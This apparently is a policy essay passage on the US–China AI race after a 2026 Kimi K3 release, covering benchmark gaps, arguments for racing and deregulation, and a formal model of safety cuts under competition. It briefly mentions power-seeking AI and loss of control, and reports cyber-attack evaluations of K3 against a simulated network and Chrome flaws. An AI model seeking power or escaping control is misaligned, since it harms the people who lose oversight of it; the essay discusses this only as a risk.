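Three months later, on 16 July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this close to the American frontier for another six months. Talk of a Sputnik moment returned. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

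They had good evidence. Arena, where people compare models' work without knowing which model produced it, ranked K3 first for front-end coding, the part of a website that users see. The Decoder reported that K3 scored 1,679 there, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the overall index of the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), K3 came third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both less than six weeks old. *Kimi K3* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, reports that the model came second on a test of office work. The test used private files, so Moonshot can't have trained K3 on the answers.

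On harder technical work K3 did much worse. It solved about 39 percent of the problems in the top tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which some American models scored close to 90. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes had K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about half the time. Moonshot AI conceded in its launch post, *Kimi K3*, that the model's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

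Markets reacted less to K3 than they had to R1. By early afternoon on 17 July Nvidia was down 1.2 percent. The chipmaker TSMC fell 7 percent and the investment company SoftBank 9 percent, but chip stocks had already been falling. Z.ai, a Chinese company with a competing model, lost almost 30 percent, so some investors evidently saw K3 as a threat to its Chinese rivals.

A shortage of computing power also limited K3's practical importance. Grace Shao, an analyst whom Gordon interviewed, described Chinese labs in general as short of chips, capital and talent. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3*, during the model's first days, that access was "spotty" and few people had managed to try it. A lab needs chips to serve customers as well as to train models, so a high score doesn't show that it can serve as many people as its rivals can.

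### Counting the months

A gap in months usually means how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current best. The forward-looking gap is a forecast, and it may well be longer for a follower with fewer chips.

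A gap in ECI points can also be converted into months if progress is steady. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. K3 scored 157.3 when the best model, Fable 5, had 162.5. At that rate, the 5.2-point gap equals about 4.4 months, or between 2.4 and 6.6 months given the margin of error on K3's own score. Release dates give a similar estimate, since K3's score lies between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 5.3 and 4.4 months before it.

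By the same method, R1 had been only 3 points, or about two and a half months, behind o1. K3 was therefore further from the frontier than R1 had been, despite the headlines. Mowshowitz observed that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If so, the surprise came more from people's expectations than from a jump in Chinese progress.

Other estimates differ widely. The table's figures for cyber tasks come from the UK's AI Security Institute, as reported in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). The figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an April 2026 model, come from CAISI (2026).

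| What was compared | Measured by | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | ECI (Epoch AI) | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | ECI (Epoch AI) | 4 on average |
| Two Chinese open-weight models, 2026 | UK institute's cyber tests | 4–7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's benchmarks | about 8 |
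| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Mowshowitz's judgment | at least 4, probably 6 |

The choice of benchmarks explains most of the spread. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths. The ECI covers a wider range and adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty. DeepSeek picked the tests on which V4 Pro's gap was two months. CAISI committed to its own set in advance and included some tests that no developer could have seen. The ECI supports CAISI's finding of a large gap, though some might suspect an American agency of wanting that result. On the ECI, V4 Pro scored within a point of GPT-5, which was eight months older.

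The comparison also depends on price. Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of K3's output, against $50 for Fable 5. But K3 tended to use more tokens, and Artificial Analysis found that it cost about as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol. On the office-work test, K3 cost more than Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was further behind in ability but far cheaper, so a buyer with a small budget might reasonably conclude that China wasn't behind at all.

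Most comparisons also leave out unreleased models. OpenAI announced o3 a month before R1 appeared but did not release it until April 2025. R1 was 7.3 points behind o3's eventual score, a gap of about six months rather than two and a half. However, the version OpenAI announced may have been weaker than the one it released. K3's rankings excluded Mythos, as RANE (2026) noted. Including it would hardly change K3's ECI gap, since scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview scored about the same as Fable 5, but American labs may have had stronger models in development.

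Some of the Chinese models' ability may also have come from American ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them on purpose. Mowshowitz judged K3 "somewhat distilled". A lab can use distillation to follow closely behind a stronger model, but can't easily use it to overtake that model.

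By early August 2026 neither side had improved on its best score, so the gap was still 5.2 points on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, scored 161.6, just below Fable 5, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released on 2 August, scored 156.4, just below K3. The gap in time had grown to about five months, because American models had passed K3's level in March and no Chinese model had yet beaten K3.

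## From surprise to race: the argument and the objections

DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 were only months behind the best American models. That doesn't settle whether the United States should respond by racing. The argument for racing needs several more claims:

1. The surprise shows that a rival is close behind or ahead.
2. The rival wants the same prize.
3. Coming second would be very costly.
4. Moving fast, with fewer rules, is the way to stay ahead.
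5. So the country should race.

### The case for racing

The journalist Fareed Zakaria thought DeepSeek's R1 was "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik". He argues in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that the Soviets had shown their strength in space, but few people believed their economy as a whole was more advanced than America's. DeepSeek, by contrast, was a private company that had succeeded cheaply in what he considers the most important technology for the future, despite years of American chip bans.

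Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, gives a fuller version in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025). He recalls that after Sputnik the federal government launched an expensive crash program, which put Americans on the moon and began decades of American dominance in science and engineering. He thinks AI matters more than rockets did, because it could do almost any kind of work and become the source of most of what people read. He also argues that whoever controls a model can shape its answers, and his first example is a question about what happened on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre. He wants America to win by embracing open models and "low regulatory burdens".

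The Trump administration took a similar position in its 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers".

The first claim is fairly safe if it means only that China is close behind, since a gap of about five months is small.

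Defenders can also point to the public programs that outlasted the false alarm over missiles. The federal government paid for those programs, so they are a good precedent for funding research but a poor one for cutting regulations.

### Whether China wants the same prize

The "prize" could be leadership in a major industry, or it could be superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and lasting dominance over other countries. China's 2017 AI plan shows that it wants industrial leadership.

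The evidence for the second claim is much thinner. In a passage from *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that Rendall and colleagues quote, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and that China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

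Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made one of the best-known cases for racing in 2024, treated a Chinese national effort as still to come. He wrote that China would be a formidable adversary "if and when" the Communist Party mobilized. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects this and similar statements.

Supporters of racing can reply that a government with such a plan might well keep it secret. A company could also reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, without a government plan, and Alibaba's chief executive has said that AGI is now his company's main goal. So the premise could be true, or become true, but the public record does not establish it.

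China's official reply to the Sputnik label is weak evidence about whether China is racing, because China would have reason to publish it either way. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) appeared on 13 July, three days before Kimi K3, and is best read as an official position because the outlet belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper. It attributes the label to a "Cold War mentality" and presents DeepSeek's work as a public good for all humanity, in contrast to efforts to outcompete rivals. That claim fits a little awkwardly with the article's opening list of Chinese breakthroughs, which includes hypersonic systems, a technology best known for its use in missiles. The article also attacks "arbitrary chip restrictions", which Beijing would like Washington to drop.

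### What coming second would cost

The most alarming answer is what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. Under this doctrine, AI will at some point do most AI research. The leader's systems would then improve themselves faster than the follower's, and a small lead would keep growing. The leader could use this advantage to build new weapons, including cyberweapons and missile defenses good enough to cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner thought that if this happened quickly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". On that view, the five-month gap between the best American and Chinese models matters a great deal. Ó hÉigeartaigh criticizes the race narrative, but he also thinks it plausible that a lead could at some point become permanent.

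Others doubt that any lead would be worth so much. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence, and some analysts expect espionage to wipe out a lead before the leader could use it.

Rendall and colleagues object that the doctrine considers the harm of losing a race but leaves out three dangers of racing. First, the United States might race and lose anyway. Second, it might start a war, because governments can't count AI systems the way they count missiles, and each side could misjudge the balance or strike first for fear of falling behind. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for this to happen. Third, people might lose control of AI altogether, since a team in a hurry has less time to make sure its system does what it should. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers,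 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Aschenbrenner responded to the third danger by arguing that a country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it, slowing down at the critical moment to get safety right, whereas a country level with its rival could not. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China stands by while the United States pulls ahead, then either accepts American terms or loses a conflict that does tolerable damage. It also requires an American government that would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the current one would.

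Much of the argument for racing depends on whether superintelligence is coming soon. If it isn't, finishing second looks more like losing ground in an important industry, which hardly justifies large risks. If it is, losing the race would be worse, but so would a disaster, because a system powerful enough to give one country control of the world would also be very dangerous if people lost control of it.

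### Whether fewer rules would keep the lead

Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said the country needed to beat China. The ban did not become law.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this kind of policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even to protect national security. He says that AI capabilities spread too fast for any lead to last, citing a gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also disputes that rules slow companies down much, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and studies of environmental regulation generally find small effects on competitiveness.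 He argues that deregulation makes a country less safe, because dangerous capabilities then reach its enemies too.

Abiri's point about short leads is strong against anyone who expects a permanent advantage from ordinary competition. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who thinks a few months could be enough. The environmental evidence also comes from slower industries, and a safety test that delayed a release by three months would use more than half of a five-month lead. But China's record supports Abiri. Beijing has regulated chatbots since 2023, and Chinese companies have kept up the pace. Rampell blames overregulation for a collapse in the number of new Chinese start-ups, from 51,302 in 2018 to about 260 in 2024, yet DeepSeek emerged in that same environment.

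Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Joe Biden, accepted that American companies were in trouble but blamed a lack of competition. NYU Stern's *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (2025) quotes her at length. She compared today's technology giants to Boeing, which the government treated as a national champion and allowed to buy its last domestic rival in 1997, with bad results for its culture and safety. She thinks antitrust cases against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft helped make room for Silicon Valley's later success. If she is right, the United States could lose its lead by protecting its leading companies in the name of the race.

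A supporter of racing might concede all this and still say that one country can't slow down alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. In the paper's formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for an AI disaster, so under it pausing alone can never be the better choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

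### Whether it matters who is speaking

Many people who call for a race would profit from one. Rampell's firm invests in technology companies. In an essay against AI safety regulation, Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the industry making the same case in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, Malik (2025) says the AI business depends on hype to attract investment and political influence. He thinks the Sputnik comparison reflects "American neuroses" more than DeepSeek itself, and that DeepSeek would have caused no global panic if an American university had built it.

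None of this shows that the argument is wrong. The Air Force stood to gain from its high missile estimates, but the evidence that they were wrong came from satellite photographs. The critics have interests too. Khan was defending the policy she had pursued in office, and Abiri works at a Chinese university. A speaker's interest is a good reason to be careful with claims that nobody else can check, such as a company's account of what its unreleased models can do, but it doesn't justify ignoring an argument whose premises anyone can examine.

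### How belief in a race can start one

The race narrative may be dangerous even where it is false. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that both a real race and talk of one could lead developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. If American officials wrongly decided that China was racing to superintelligence, and so sped up and dropped safeguards, Chinese officials might notice and do the same. Each side would then have good evidence that the other was racing, even though the original belief was mistaken. This is the main objection to the race framing in a group of essays from Cambridge University, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

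*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models part of this argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, but when *e* is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, much like the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

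Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while staying second is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so it stays second as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

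| Leader's lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

The model uses the leader's true lead, but a real team can only act on the lead it believes it has. Replacing the true lead with the perceived one is a small extension that connects the model to Sputnik moments. If enmity is 1 and a shock convinces the leader that its lead has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 90 percent, even if the true lead has not changed. A shock could also increase enmity. With a lead of 0.6, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 40 percent.

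Accurate news can also be dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams usually take more risks when they know more about each other. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of 50 percent if neither team knows either team's capability, and 67 percent if both teams know both.

In the model, a leader that is further ahead is safer, which gives Aschenbrenner some support. But the model treats capabilities as fixed, so it can't show whether racing would increase the lead or just make the rival try harder.

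The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to convert a five-month gap into a value of Δ. The model assumes that teams choose their safety level once, that they all feel the same enmity, and that every precaution slows a team down, which Abiri would dispute. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that it also assumes a disaster would hurt every team equally. Real labs also don't know each other's capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rivals as seeing what a lab has built only after a delay. These doubts don't change the direction of the effect. A leader has a stronger reason to cut corners if it thinks its rival is closer or hates the idea of losing more.

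That also suggests a remedy, which is to make losing less harmful. Bova and colleagues examine a "windfall clause", under which AI companies promise to give away a share of any enormous profits. If the winner gave away half, and its rivals valued the donations as much as their own success, enmity would in effect fall by half. With a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 1, that would remove the risk. Governments would find such a promise much harder to enforce against each other.

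### One shock, many demands

*Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) reports that three well-known Americans drew different lessons from Kimi K3 within a day of its release. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, said "This is how you lose the AI race" and blamed regulation. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, questioned why American companies were spending $1 trillion on AI when China was competing while spending much less, and wanted Congress to investigate.

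The government considered restricting Chinese models, and much of Silicon Valley objected. Thorbecke (2026) agreed with the objectors in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*. She argued that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage while everyone else kept using the models, and that it would set back safety talks with Beijing.

DeepSeek had drawn similarly varied responses eighteen months earlier. Rampell wanted lighter rules, Khan wanted more competition and Amodei wanted tighter export controls. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom NYU Stern also quotes, rejected the Sputnik label, arguing that the knowledge behind AI had already spread around the world and America could not regain its dominance. She wanted the country to prepare for AI's effects instead.

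A small gap is not evidence for one of these demands over another, because each depends on a different account of why China did well. Sacks's account also has a problem, because Trump had revoked Biden's executive orders on AI in January 2025, and American labs had been working under fewer federal rules for a year and a half when K3 came out. State laws remained, but Sacks would need to show that they had slowed the labs down.

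In autumn 2026, leaders of American labs called for the industry to pace its development of frontier models. Amodei made the case in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He had long argued that democracies must stay ahead of China, and his position shows that a person can believe coming second would be harmful without concluding that everyone should go as fast as possible. A company at the frontier might also benefit from a limit on how fast others could advance the frontier. In September, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

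Some cooperation is possible even without an agreement on speed. Rendall and colleagues note that no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.
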